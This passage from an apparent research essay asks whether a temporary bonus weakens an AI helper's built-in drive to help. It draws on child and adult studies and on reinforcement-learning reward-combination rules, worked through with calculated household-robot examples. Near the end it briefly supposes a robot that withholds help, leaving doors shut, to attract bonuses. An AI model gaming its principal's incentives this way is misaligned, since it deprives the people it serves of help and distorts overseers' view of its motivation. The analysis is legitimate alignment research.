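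Children should also be disappointed when praise stops, if they valued it. The praised toddlers got no praise in the test either, and they still helped in 81% of trials. This is some evidence against the disappointment explanation, but toddlers may care less about a thank-you than about a cube that makes a machine jingle. The result fits the other two explanations better and doesn't help choose between them, because praise should be mostly harmless under both.

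A robot whose reward is a fixed sum has no counterpart to any of these processes. It has no beliefs about why it opens doors and no need to feel in charge, and its reward for opening a door doesn't depend on what it used to get for opening one.

### How long the drop lasts

The explanations differ most clearly in how long they predict the effect will last, which the classic experiments rarely measured. Goswami (2016), in *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Post-Reward Task Engagement*, points out that the laboratory studies of adults measured only what people did immediately after the reward ended. He designed an experiment that continued measuring their behavior beyond that point.

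Online workers made 30 choices in a row between solving a short maths problem and watching a funny advertisement, each lasting up to 30 seconds. The first eight choices and the last twelve carried no bonus. During the ten-choice round in between, half the participants could earn 5 cents for each correct answer, and they knew the offer would end with that round. The other participants never had the offer, so the study tests both adding and removing a bonus against a comparison group, although with maths instead of helping.

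In the first study, with 77 participants, the paid group chose maths 88% of the time during the bonus, compared with 61% for the control group. On the first choice after the bonus ended, the paid group dropped to 53%, while the control group was at 72%. The drop lasted only a few choices, and over all twelve choices without a bonus, the two groups were nearly equal, at 66% and 65%.

Goswami then combined ten of his studies, with 1,098 participants. The sharp initial drop and the recovery both appeared again. Over the whole final round, people who had earned the bonus chose slightly more maths, relative to where they had started, than people who hadn't.

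A lasting loss of interest can't explain a drop that disappears within minutes. Disappointment fits the timing better, but these participants had known that the bonus was temporary. Larger bonuses also made the drop smaller, although all three explanations predict a bigger one. Goswami's own explanation is that people try to balance effort and leisure, so they took a break after the bonus had got them to do more maths than usual.

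The toddlers who had earned cubes can't have been resting from extra work, because every child in the test had helped exactly five times beforehand, with or without cubes. Their result also doesn't look like a dip on the first trial or two, since a gap of 36 points over nine trials amounts to about three more missed trials per child. But the test had only nine trials of at most 30 seconds each, so a drop that lasted ten minutes would have produced the same result as one that lasted a year.

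The adults' results are therefore good evidence that a drop after payment can be brief, but not that it always is. Solving maths problems on a screen doesn't obviously help anyone, and an adult who does online tasks for a living may react to 5 cents differently from a child given a toy. Goswami also cites field studies of adults, on topics such as schoolwork and giving up smoking, in which temporary rewards did no lasting harm and sometimes had a benefit. He deliberately left out studies of charitable acts such as giving blood, which would have been the closest to helping.

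A fixed sum correctly predicts that the adults return to the control group's level, but wrongly predicts that they approach it from above.

### One value system in the brain

In *Neural basis of the undermining effect of monetary reward on intrinsic motivation* (2010), Murayama, Matsumoto and colleagues looked for the effect in brain scans. They paid people according to their performance on a task, then counted how often participants did it voluntarily. Payment reduced this count, and activity also fell in parts of the prefrontal cortex and in the anterior striatum, a region deep in the brain involved in learning from reward.

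They conclude that one system in the brain combines the value of the payment with the value of the task itself. They also present undermining as a challenge to theories of reinforcement learning, which tend to assume that more money always means more motivation. The scans are consistent with the behaviour, but they don't show why people valued the task less. A region that tracks value might be less active whether someone felt controlled, was disappointed or wanted a break.

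*Neurocognitive effects of interest on reward valuation and effort investment* reports a related argument by the psychologist Kim and cites work by Bardach and Murayama. On this view, rewards and interest use the same dopamine circuits, so a sharp distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic motivation is misleading. How much each contributes can change over time and depends on whether people experience a reward as controlling or as something they endorse.

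This makes people more like the household robot, whose drive to help and bonus also end up in one channel. But a shared channel doesn't determine whether a bonus undermines helping. A robot that simply adds the two rewards also has one channel, and its helping should recover after the bonus is withdrawn. The toddlers who had earned a cube for helping ended up helping less than the neutral group, so either the cube must have changed something other than the total reward while they were earning it, or its absence must have counted against helping afterwards.

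## Combination rules that weaken the drive

If the drive and the bonus are added together, the household robot should go back to helping as before once the bonus ends. Under other combination rules, the month of bonuses can leave the drive with less influence than it had, and the robot's old behaviour may no longer be optimal.

We can try each rule on the same robot. Opening a door for the recipient earns 0.6 from the drive, the robot's own work earns 0.4, and for one month each opened door also earns a bonus of 1. Before the bonus, the robot helps 73% of the time under the softmax rule at a temperature of 0.2. A greedy robot, which always picks the action with the highest estimate, helps every time.

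Of the rules below, the cap, the maximum, the contrast with past rewards and the gate are illustrations. The others come from published systems, most of which balance a task reward against curiosity rather than helping. All the figures for the robot were calculated, not measured.

### A cap and a maximum

Suppose the designer caps the robot's reward for any one act at 1. During the month of bonuses, helping with a door then gives a reward of 1 instead of 1.6, and the robot helps 95% of the time. When the bonus stops, the reward returns to 0.6, which is below the cap. The robot's estimate drifts down to 0.6, and its helping returns to 73%. The cap applies to each act separately, so the earlier bonuses don't affect later rewards.

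The cap does harm while the bonus lasts. Suppose the manufacturer puts sensors on both the kitchen door and the cupboard that the recipient seldom uses, and opening the cupboard earns only 0.1 from the drive. Under a fixed sum, the kitchen door earns 1.6 and the cupboard 1.1, and the robot opens the kitchen door 92% of the time. Under the cap, both earn exactly 1, and the robot opens each 49% of the time. Before the bonus, it opened the kitchen door 69% of the time. The bonus has therefore reduced useful help, even though the same bonus is offered for opening either one.

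Taking the larger of drive and bonus has a similar effect. The reward for the paid door rises from 0.6 to 1 with the bonus and returns to 0.6 when the bonus ends. Any bonus of at least 0.6 makes the rewards for the two doors equal, whereas under the cap this takes a bonus of at least 0.9. A bonus below 0.6 doesn't change the reward for the kitchen door.

### Dividing rewards by their spread

Neural networks learn badly when rewards are tiny at some times and huge at others, so many programs rescale them. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) divided its agents' rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of their returns. *RLeXplore* (2024) compared three treatments of curiosity rewards and found that almost all of these rewards failed to make agents explore without rescaling. A robot's designer would therefore have good reason to rescale rewards.

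Suppose the divisor is 1 before the bonus and the bonus raises it to 4 by the end of the month. While the bonus lasts, a door is worth 1.6 ÷ 4 = 0.4 and the robot's own work is worth 0.1, so the robot helps 82% of the time. If the divisor is still 4 after the bonus stops, a door is worth 0.15, and the robot helps only 56% of the time once it has relearned its estimates.

A greedy robot's choices would not change, because dividing every reward by the same number keeps their order. But the softmax rule depends on the gap between the estimates, which has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.05, so at the same temperature the robot chooses almost at random.

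The loss fades as the divisor comes back down, and how quickly that happens depends on how the program averages. A cumulative average gives every past reward the same weight. Suppose it covers 1,000 rewards from before the bonus and 1,000 from the month itself. If we ignore changes in the average reward, the squared divisor after $n$ more rewards is

$$1 + 15 \times \frac{2000}{2000 + n}$$

A forgetting average instead reduces the weight of older rewards with each new one. If it replaces 1% of the old estimate each time, the squared divisor after $n$ choices without the bonus is $1 + 15 \times 0.99^n$. The table shows how many of these choices each average needs.

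| Divisor | Chance of helping | Choices needed, cumulative average | Choices needed, forgetting average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 62% | 8,000 | 161 |
| 1.1 | 71% | about 141,000 | 425 |

At 1,000 choices a month, the robot with the cumulative average needs nearly twelve years to get back to 71%, which may be too late to help the same recipient. *K-Score* (2026) notes that running averages of this kind depend on their decay rates and window sizes, which becomes a problem when the distribution of rewards changes during learning. That distribution changes both when a bonus is added and when it is withdrawn.

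Very short memory also has a drawback. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) considers agents that learn by policy gradient, a method that adjusts the policy directly according to the returns it produces. In each round of training, the program subtracts the average return from each return and divides the result by the standard deviation. The paper proves that, with this adjustment, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not affect learning.

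In our example, the bonus is precisely such a change. If we multiply 0.6 and 0.4 by six and subtract two, we get 1.6 and 0.4, the two rewards with the bonus in force. A robot that rescales this way would therefore lose nothing when the bonus ended, but the bonus wouldn't have increased its helping in the first place. (With a third option, such as the cupboard, this would generally no longer be true.)

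### Dividing only some of the rewards

So far the program has divided every reward by the same number. Many systems rescale only one kind of reward, which can raise or lower the drive's weight relative to everything else.

Chen and colleagues found that a curiosity-driven agent did better when the program rescaled the game score by its running average and spread. Our robot's equivalent of the game score is the reward from its own work plus the bonus, excluding the drive. If the bonus raises the divisor for these rewards to 4, the robot's own work is worth only 0.1 after the month, while a door still earns 0.6. The robot then helps 92% of the time until the divisor recovers, so the recipient gets more help than before and the house gets dirtier.

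*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes the opposite arrangement, in which the program divides only the intrinsic reward by the spread of intrinsic returns. A bonus can change that spread only through the robot's behaviour. If the robot opens a door at nearly every opportunity for a month, its drive gives almost the same reward each time, so the spread shrinks and dividing by it makes the drive's reward larger afterwards.

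*Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) scales the task reward in proportion to a running average of the rescaled intrinsic reward, to keep the two at roughly the same size. In our robot, that step alone would reduce helping, because a month of frequent helping would raise the reward for the robot's own work. The drive gives an average reward of 0.44 per choice when the robot helps 73% of the time, and 0.60 when it nearly always helps. The reward for its own work would therefore rise from 0.4 to about 0.55, and helping would fall to 57% until the running average came down again.

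In these examples, the robot helps either 56% or 92% of the time after the same bonus, depending on the rescaling. To tell whether a bonus is safe, a designer therefore has to check what the program divides and by what.

### Contrast with past pay

In all the examples so far, the robot recovers if it carries on for long enough. A rule that compares each reward with earlier ones can stop it from carrying on. Suppose the robot learns from an adjusted reward,

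$$r_{\text{adjusted}} = r + 0.5\,(r - m)$$

where $r$ is the drive plus any bonus for opening a door, and $m$ is a running average of what opening doors has earned in the past. Each door moves $m$ a tenth of the way towards the latest $r$. This is a milder version of the disappointment that some psychologists suspect in children whose rewards have stopped.

Before the bonus, $r$ and $m$ are both 0.6, so the adjustment is zero. By the end of the month, both are 1.6. The first door without a bonus has an adjusted reward of 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 1.6) = 0.1, which is less than the 0.4 for the robot's own work. Each door the robot opens lowers $m$ and so raises the adjusted reward, which passes 0.4 on the ninth door after the first.

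A greedy robot that judges an action by its latest reward will never open those nine doors. It opens one door, gets a reward of 0.1 and turns to its own work. Its estimate for doors then stays at 0.1 and $m$ stays at 1.5, because both change only when it opens a door. A control robot that never had the bonus opens a door every time. This is undermining in the full sense, and it lasts indefinitely, although the drive would still give a reward of 0.6 per door.

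The robot can recover if it occasionally tries the option it rates lower. With the softmax rule, it still opens a door 18% of the time after the first disappointing door. It needs about 29 choices on average to open nine more, compared with 12 for the control, and then its helping rate rises back to 73%.

The trap also requires estimates that change faster than the average of past bonuses. If the robot updates both with a step size of 0.1, its estimate for doors falls from 1.6 to a minimum of about 0.57, which is still above 0.4, because most of the contrast fades by the time the high estimate does. With a step size of 0.25 for the estimate, a greedy robot still never stops helping, but with 0.3 it stops after opening seven doors without a bonus and doesn't start again. A small change in a setting unrelated to helping can therefore determine whether the robot permanently stops helping.

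### A gate set by the drive's share

Another rule could weaken the drive by multiplying it by $g$, a running average of the drive's share of the reward for helping by opening a door. This loosely imitates the explanation that people who are paid for a task conclude they were only doing it for the money.

Without a bonus, the drive's share is 1 and the gate $g$ is fully open. With the bonus, the share is 0.6 ÷ 1.6 = 0.375, and after a long month $g$ has settled at that value. The first unpaid door is therefore worth 0.375 × 0.6 = 0.225, so the robot's own work is the better choice.

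Each unpaid door has a share of 1, so opening it raises the gate $g$ a little. If $g$ moves a tenth of the way toward 1 each time, the robot must open six more doors before the reward passes 0.4. A greedy robot that judges doors by the latest one doesn't open those six, just as under the contrast rule. A softmax robot helps 29% of the time after the first unpaid door and then recovers, a little sooner than it would under the contrast rule.

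The gate directly violates the premise that the combination rule leaves the drive's weight alone. The contrast rule weakens the drive less obviously. The amount it subtracts changes, but the drive's formula and weight do not, so a researcher who checked only the weight would miss the effect.

### Comparisons in people

People seem to value rewards by comparison, though not quite as the contrast rule describes. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, reanalysed an experiment by Bavard and others in which 800 people learned which of two symbols gave a reward more often. The better symbol in each pair gave a reward 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. The reward was 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others.

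The experimenters then offered people a choice between the worse symbol from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better symbol from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. People chose the more valuable symbol only 42% of the time. They had apparently learned which symbol was better in each pair, but gave too little weight to how much each symbol was worth.

One explanation is range adaptation, in which people rescale a reward by the lowest and highest rewards in the same context:

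$$\frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

For our robot, the range before the bonus runs from 0.4 to 0.6, so opening a door scores 1 and its own work scores 0. If the robot still uses a maximum of 1.6 after the bonus is withdrawn, opening a door scores only 0.17. If it never lowers that maximum, the loss is permanent.

Molinaro and Collins propose that people instead combine the actual reward with a signal for reaching their goal, which is 1 if they picked the best available option and 0 otherwise. In the 800-person experiment, the goal signal had an average weight of 0.56, and this model accounted for more participants than range adaptation did. If our robot used the same weights and still treated a paid door as the best option after the bonus ended, neither of its options would reach the goal, and the gap between them would shrink from 0.65 to 0.09.

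Both models shrink the gap between helping and the robot's own work, but neither reverses the order, so a greedy robot would go on helping under either. They measure both options against the same standard, while the contrast rule measures helping against its own past rewards. This doesn't settle what happened to the toddlers who had earned cubes, because the people in these experiments were learning which symbols paid and weren't helping anyone.

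### Learned weights

A designer can let the program learn the drive's weight instead of fixing it. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) does this for curiosity. A small neural network gives the curiosity reward in each state a weight between 0.1 and 2. The network learns to make the weighted curiosity reward correlate with the task reward that follows, so curiosity counts for more where it tends to lead to success. A mild penalty pulls the weight towards 1.

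They tested it in five small grid worlds. In two of them, where an agent had to open doors in the right way to succeed, the weights fell nearly to their minimum by the end of training, when the task reward had become reliable. In a large empty room, where the agent almost never found the task reward at first, the weights stayed close to 1 because there was almost no task reward to correlate with.

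If the weight on our robot's drive fell to 0.1, opening a door would earn 0.06, and the robot would help 15% of the time. It is hard to predict whether a helping bonus would have this effect. The drive and the bonus reward the same act, so they would correlate well, which should favour a high weight while the bonus lasts. But the experiments suggest that the weight tends to fall once the reward is reliable.

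It is also unclear what would happen to the weight after the bonus ends. The empty room shows that a weight can stay near 1 when there is little task reward, but not that a weight that has already fallen will recover. The penalty would pull it back up, perhaps slowly. However, the robot would still earn reward from its own work, so opening doors would coincide with earning less reward.

In *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022) train an agent only on a weighted count of events, such as eating and drinking. The program adjusts the weights until these events push the agent's policy in the same direction as the task reward does. They describe this as keeping the two motivations consistent.

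Suppose one of our robot's events is opening a door for the recipient, and its weight starts at 0.6. During the month of bonuses, opening doors increases the robot's total reward, so the weight should stay positive. Afterwards, only the robot's own work earns reward, and every door it opens takes time away from that work. The weight should then fall, and nothing prevents it from dropping below 0.6.

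However, the control robot would lose its drive too, since doors never earned it any task reward. Comparing the two robots might therefore show no undermining, because neither would still be helping. In these systems, the built-in reward exists to serve the task reward, so nothing protects a drive that lowers the task reward, even if nobody ever offers a bonus. Bahrpeyma makes a related point about learned rewards: choosing them by how well the agent performs doesn't guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same.

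### Constrained optimisation

Some published rules put the built-in reward second on purpose. Chen and colleagues wanted curiosity to help an agent find points in a video game without distracting it once it had found them. They require the agent to earn as much task reward as the best possible policy would, and let curiosity choose only among the policies that do:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{\text{task}}(\pi) + J_{\text{curiosity}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{task}}(\pi')$$

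$J$ is the expected return from each kind of reward. Nobody knows the highest possible score in advance, so the program estimates it by training a second policy on the task reward alone. The main policy learns from the curiosity reward plus $(1 + \alpha)$ times the task reward. The program raises $\alpha$ when the main policy scores lower than the second policy and lowers $\alpha$ when it scores higher.

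This worked well for games. Chen and colleagues tested it on 61 Atari games and calculated that their method had a 65% chance of beating an agent trained on the score alone. The usual sum of score and curiosity had a 49% chance, or roughly even odds.

For our robot, the task reward is its own work plus any bonus. Without a bonus, opening a door earns no task reward, while its own work earns 0.4. The constraint therefore rules out helping whenever it takes time from that work. (In terms of the multiplier, $(1 + \alpha) \times 0.4$ exceeds 0.6 once $\alpha$ is above 0.5.) During the bonus month, opening a door earns 1, and the robot does it every time. When the bonus ends, the robot stops, so the add-and-remove test finds no difference between it and a control robot that never helped.

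The drive still affects the robot's choice when the options have equal task rewards. If the bonus applies to both the kitchen door and the cupboard, each earns a task reward of 1, and the robot picks the kitchen door because it scores higher on the drive. This is a better result than the cap produces in the same situation.

A designer who cares mainly about helping could instead give the drive priority over the bonus. The robot would maximize the reward from its drive and use the bonus only to choose among policies that achieve that maximum. It would then open the kitchen door before, during and after the month, however large the manufacturer's bonus for the cupboard. But it would also neglect its own work whenever it could help even slightly, so the designer would need to set a sensible limit on the drive.

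### Making the drive potential-based

Potential-based shaping can subordinate the drive even more thoroughly. The 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell applies to a drive as well as to a bonus. If the drive has the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, it can't change which policies are optimal, because the potentials of the states in between cancel out. Over $N$ steps, its discounted total is $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't change the state it started in, but it may be able to choose where it finishes, so in tasks that end, the designer usually sets the final potential to zero. The value of every action in a state then shifts by the same amount:

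$$Q^*_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q^*_{\text{old}}(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) convert curiosity rewards into this form in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. The program gives the agent these rewards as usual until the last step of an episode, then subtracts them all, enlarging the deduction to offset discounting. For example, if our robot received 0.6 for a door on the first step of a 100-step episode with a discount factor of 0.99, it would lose 1.62 on the last step.

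The drive then adds nothing to the robot's total reward. It can still guide an inexperienced robot, because the deduction comes long after the doors that caused it. Forbes and colleagues consider this delay an advantage because the agent follows the drive's hints early on and drops them once it has learned which actions increase its total reward. If the drive is helpfulness, the agent then stops helping the recipient.

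The experiments show that the method works as intended for curiosity. In one grid world, an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With the largest curiosity reward, ordinary agents needed about 6.1 million training steps to settle and then took 62 steps per episode. Agents with a converted reward that also subtracted its running average needed 1.3 million training steps and then took 51 steps per episode. Agents with the converted reward but without that subtraction failed almost completely, as did agents with no curiosity reward.

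The guarantee covers only drives whose reward at each step does not depend on the agent's later actions. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, warn that most rewards based on empowerment fail this condition. A drive that scores the recipient's options in a simulator with randomly moving agents might still satisfy it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) offers another conversion with the same aim. Its proof assumes that the learning algorithm never settles on an unstable policy, and this conversion also leads to behaviour that is optimal for the task reward alone.

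Such guarantees have failed before. Bahrpeyma describes a 2015 method for turning advice into a potential that was later found to change the optimal policy. Its replacement, PIES, solves this by gradually reducing the advice's influence to zero, but applying it to a helping drive would remove the drive.

### Making the bonus potential-based instead

The same formula protects the drive if the designer applies it to the bonus. The robot's basic reward is then the reward for its own work plus its drive, and the bonus can't change which behaviour maximises that total.

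In our example, each choice is a separate episode that ends with a potential of zero. If the potential is −1 at the start, the bonus is 0 − (−1) = 1, whichever action the robot takes. A door is then worth 1.6 and the robot's own work 1.4. The gap remains 0.2, so the robot still helps 73% of the time.

Even this bonus temporarily affects the robot's behavior after it ends. At that point, both estimates are too high by 1. The robot opens doors more often than it does its own work, so it corrects the estimate for doors sooner. For a while, opening doors seems worse relative to its own work than it really is, and the chance of helping falls to about 56% before recovering.

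To keep the guarantee, the manufacturer must also subtract the remaining potential when it switches the bonus off. Suppose the potential is again 1 for an open door and 0 for a shut one, and the bonus ends while the door is open. The robot has already earned its reward for opening the door. Without the final deduction, it keeps that reward and so gains from having the door open on the last day.

Bahrpeyma describes a similar problem in systems that revise a potential during training and recalculate rewards stored in memory. If the program updates $\Phi(s')$ but leaves $\Phi(s)$ at its old value, the terms no longer cancel. He raises this concern about a 2026 method by Müller and Kudenko, which gets its potential from a model that interprets images and text. The published description doesn't make clear whether their program avoids the mistake, so he leaves open whether the guarantee holds.

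### The rules compared

The percentages below are for the softmax robot with a single door. Before the bonus, this robot helps 73% of the time. For the contrast rule and the gate, the robot judges each action by its latest reward.

| Combination rule | Where it comes from | During the bonus | Just after removal | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1 on total reward | Illustration | 95%, but useful and useless paid help earn the same | Above 73%, falling | 73% |
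| Larger of drive and bonus | Illustration | 95%, with the same flaw | Above 73%, falling | 73% |
| All rewards divided by their spread (divisor of 4) | Published technique, as in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* | 82% | Falls to 56% once the robot relearns | 73%, but very slowly with a cumulative average |
| Contrast with past pay | Illustration | 99.8% | 18% after one unpaid door | 73%; a greedy robot never helps again |
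| Gate set by the drive's share | Illustration | 98% | 29% after one unpaid door | 73%; a greedy robot never helps again |
| Learned weights | Published, Nguyen and Nguyen; Wang and colleagues | Depends on whether the drive goes together with pay | Depends on the weight learned during the bonus | No guarantee; the drive may fade even without a bonus |
| Constrained optimisation | Published, Chen and colleagues | Helps because it pays | Stops helping once it relearns | Helps only when that costs no pay, as before the bonus |
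| Potential-based drive | Published, Forbes and colleagues | Helps because it pays | Own work is best again | Own work is best, as before the bonus |
| Potential-based bonus | Published formula, applied here to a helping bonus | 73% | Dips to about 56% | 73% |

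## Drives that depend on what the helper has learned

Even if the designer keeps the reward a fixed sum with constant weights, the household robot's drive may have changed by the end of the month of bonuses. The recovery argument holds only if the drive gives the same reward for the same situation before and after the month. If the robot calculates its drive from a model of the house or the recipient, it keeps updating that model during the month, while the bonus is changing what it does and therefore what it sees.

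### Curiosity that runs out

Boedecker, Lampe and Riedmiller (2013), in *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards*, simulated a loss of this kind. Their agent had a drive for curiosity rather than for helping, and there were no other agents in its environment.

The agent had two ways of choosing an action, loosely based on two regions of the brain's striatum. A habitual system stored a value for each action, much as Q-learning does. It was fast, but the agent had to repeat a whole sequence of actions several times before a change at the end affected its choices at the beginning. A planning system kept a model of which action leads where and searched it for the best sequence, so it reacted at once when a goal lost its value. Each search took about 350 milliseconds, while looking up a habit took less than one. The agent therefore searched only when better information seemed worth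 more than the reward it would normally earn in that time, so it relied more on habit when it had been getting more reward.

The curiosity reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ was

$$I(s,a) = \iota \sum_{s'} \left|\Delta\mu(s' \mid s,a)\right|$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's estimate of how likely the action is to lead to state $s'$, $\Delta\mu$ is the latest change in that estimate, and $\iota$ is a constant set to 2. So the agent earned reward for improving its model.

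A reward like this runs out as the agent learns. Suppose an agent is learning whether a door handle works, and the handle always does. Its estimate that the handle will work starts at 1/2, as if it had already seen one success and one failure. The first success moves the estimate to 2/3, the second to 3/4, and the tenth to 11/12. The estimate can rise by at most 1/2 in total, and the first ten tries use up five sixths of that. For curiosity rewards, this decline is intended. *Deep Intrinsically Motivated Exploration in Continuous Control* (2022) says that intrinsic reward should shrink as an agent repeats an action, so that the agent gets "bored" and moves on.

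Boedecker and colleagues placed an agent in a simulated playroom. A blue box started music, a red box stopped it, a switch turned the light on or off, and a toy monkey did nothing. The agent had to bring both its eye and its hand to an object before it could use it, and in the dark it couldn't tell the boxes apart. It received a reward of 1 for getting the music on and the light off. Doing nothing earned 0.005 and every other action carried a penalty of 0.02, so an agent with nothing else to gain would sit still. The researchers measured activity as the share of choices other than doing nothing.

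The experimenters withdrew the goal reward after 50 episodes in one condition and 200 in another. They overwrote the agent's stored value for the goal with a number close to zero, assuming that an intelligent agent would detect the loss immediately. Activity dropped sharply after the early withdrawal. This was undermining in the strict sense, because a control agent that had curiosity but had never received the goal reward was still active over the same period.

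Boedecker and colleagues trace the drop to where the agent had spent its time. While the goal reward lasted, the habitual system controlled behavior and kept cutting exploration short to return to the goal. The agent therefore learned the area around its usual route very well and the rest of the playroom poorly. When the reward stopped, searching no longer meant giving up reward, and the planning system took over. But there was nothing left to learn along the route, so the planning system had no reason to act.

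The control agent eventually became just as inactive, because its curiosity also ran out once it had learned what there was to learn. The agents forgot almost nothing, so their curiosity never returned.

The recovery argument depends on how the curiosity reward entered the agent's decisions. The planner added it only after its search, so it counted what the agent could learn from the next action but not from later ones. The habitual system didn't receive it at all. In a fixed sum, the drive is part of the reward at every step, and the prospect of later rewards also counts. When Boedecker and colleagues put curiosity inside the planner's search, unexplored parts of the playroom could attract the agent from a distance, and the drop in activity became much smaller. They therefore preferred the short-sighted version as a model of people, since it fits the psychological findings better. The smaller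 drop also suggests that a helper that learns from a fixed sum would show a weaker effect than the headline result.

A helping drive based on the recipient's present situation doesn't fade as the helper learns. If she can reach two cells with the door shut and eight with it open, opening it adds 2 bits to her empowerment every time, however practised the robot becomes. Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agents are a partial exception, because a partner who has just eaten has little deficit left to reduce. But the partner gets hungry again, whereas a curious agent doesn't become ignorant again unless it forgets or the world changes.

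A designer could still build a helper with a drive that runs out, such as a robot rewarded for learning what the recipient likes. The robot would pay her a lot of attention in the first weeks, and a month of bonuses would make the drive run out sooner.

### An offer of payment as evidence

In an assistance game, the robot uses the recipient's actions to update its belief about what she wants. It may also draw conclusions from an offer of payment, since whoever makes the offer usually has a reason.

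Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, analysed the human version of this problem. A principal, such as a parent or an employer, knows how unpleasant a task is. The agent has only a rough private impression of it, $\sigma$. The principal chooses a bonus $b$ for success, and the agent then takes on the task if

$$\theta\,(V + b) \geq \mathbb{E}[c \mid \sigma, b]$$

where $\theta$ is his chance of success, $V$ is what success is worth to him without the bonus, and $c$ is the cost of the effort.

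The bonus appears on both sides, as an ordinary incentive on the left and as an influence on how costly the agent expects the task to be on the right. If he already knew the cost, his motivation would be a fixed sum of $\theta V - c$ from the task and $\theta b$ from the bonus, and ending the bonus would leave the task's part unchanged. When he doesn't know the cost, the two parts can't be separated this way.

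In equilibrium, a principal offers at least as large a bonus when she knows the task is worse, because she fears that the agent has already formed a bad impression of it and will refuse without extra pay. The agent understands this, so he treats a larger bonus as bad news about the task. He is still more likely to do the task while the bonus is on offer, but he thinks less of it afterwards, whatever he does and however it turns out. Doing the task again might correct his opinion, but as Bénabou and Tirole point out, he may be too discouraged to try.

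The same thing can happen to the household robot. Suppose its drive for opening a door is 0.75 times the probability that the recipient wants it opened. The robot starts out 80% sure that she does, so the drive is worth 0.6, and its own work is worth 0.4 as usual. Suppose the manufacturer mostly offers bonuses in homes where robots open few doors, often because the owners decline the help. If an offer is twice as likely in a home where people don't want the help, each offer should halve the robot's odds that the help is wanted.

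The manufacturer announces the bonus at the start of the month and again halfway through. With each announcement, the odds halve, from 4:1 to 2:1 and then to 1:1, and the drive falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and then to 0.375. The robot keeps opening doors because each opened door also earns the bonus of 1, so an observer wouldn't notice the drive weakening. When the bonus stops, opening a door is worth 0.375, less than the robot's own work. A greedy robot then stops helping, although the drive's formula and weight are the same as before.

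How long the loss lasts depends on what else the robot counts as evidence. If it learns only from offers, its belief that help is wanted stays at 50% indefinitely. But if offers are more common where help is unwanted, a day without an offer is mild evidence that help is wanted. Suppose offers come on 40% of days in homes where help is unwanted and on 20% of days in homes where it is wanted. One day without an offer then multiplies the odds that help is wanted by 0.8 ÷ 0.6, which brings the drive back to 0.43, and the robot starts helping again. If the figures are 2% and 1%, the robot needs 14 such days before it helps again. The recipient's behaviour can restore the belief faster, for instance if the robot sees her struggling with the handle.

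The example also treats the announcements as two independent pieces of evidence. If the later one only repeats the earlier one, the robot should count them as one. Its drive would then stop falling at 0.5, and it would go on helping.

The robot's conclusion may be right. If the manufacturer targets homes where people don't want help, this recipient probably doesn't want it either, and she is better off with a robot that does its own work. The robot opens fewer doors than the control, but the drive has worked as its designer intended. If the manufacturer picked her home by lottery, the offer is no evidence of what she wants, and the robot has withheld help she wanted because of a mistaken inference.

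A researcher who runs the add-and-remove test should choose at random which robots get the bonus. Otherwise, robots in the bonus group might help less only because the manufacturer chose homes where helping was already low. Bénabou and Tirole warn that someone who only compares people's rewards with their results may wrongly conclude that rewards backfire, because principals offer the most to those least likely to do the work. Random assignment prevents this mistake in the researcher's comparison, but the robot can still misread the offer unless its model accounts for the random assignment.

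Warneken and Tomasello's toddlers were in a similar position. Which children got cubes was random, but they had no way of knowing that, and a child could have taken the cube as a sign that picking up pens is a chore. This would explain why the children who got cubes helped less afterwards. But it assumes that a 20-month-old can reason about an adult's motives, which seems as demanding as reasoning about her own.

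### When payment is good news

Bénabou and Tirole's result that payment can lower motivation requires the payer to know something the agent doesn't, and to be keener to pay when the news is bad. If the payer is keener to pay when the news is good, a bonus raises motivation. They give the example of a manager who moves from a fixed salary to running a new division, with pay tied to results. Her employer would not have given that job to someone he distrusted, so the new contract should make her more confident.

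The recipient might pay the robot with her own money because she badly wants the doors opened. If offers are twice as likely when people want the help, each offer doubles the odds that they want it. For each of the two cases, the table shows the drive and the chance of helping once the bonus has stopped. The chances are for the softmax robot at a temperature of 0.2, after it has relearned its value estimates and before it has seen further evidence.

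| Offers received | Drive if offers suggest that help is unwanted | Chance of helping | Drive if offers suggest that help is wanted | Chance of helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 73% | 0.60 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 62% | 0.67 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.375 | 47% | 0.71 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 32% | 0.73 | 84% |

The robot was already 80% sure, so its drive could fall much further than it could rise. Certainty would raise it only to 0.75, while the opposite belief could reduce it to zero. Good news could raise the drive more in a robot that started out doubtful.

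The gain may also disappear when the payments stop. If an offer is a sign that the recipient values the help, then when the offers end, the robot would have to work out whether she no longer values it or has run out of money.

The timing of a reward can also change what the recipient infers from it. Bénabou and Tirole contrast a promised reward with one that comes as a surprise afterwards, such as a bicycle for a child who has worked hard at school. The parents didn't have to give it, so the child can take it as a sign that they appreciated the work. A robot could infer the same from an unannounced payment, provided its model distinguishes a promised payment from a gift.

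A robot that draws conclusions from offers also has a reason to influence them. Bénabou and Tirole describe Anton Souvorov's two-period version of their model, in which the agent gains by appearing unmotivated because the principal then offers more. If a robot had learned that bonuses go to homes where few doors are opened, it could earn a bonus by leaving doors shut.

### A month of records from one door

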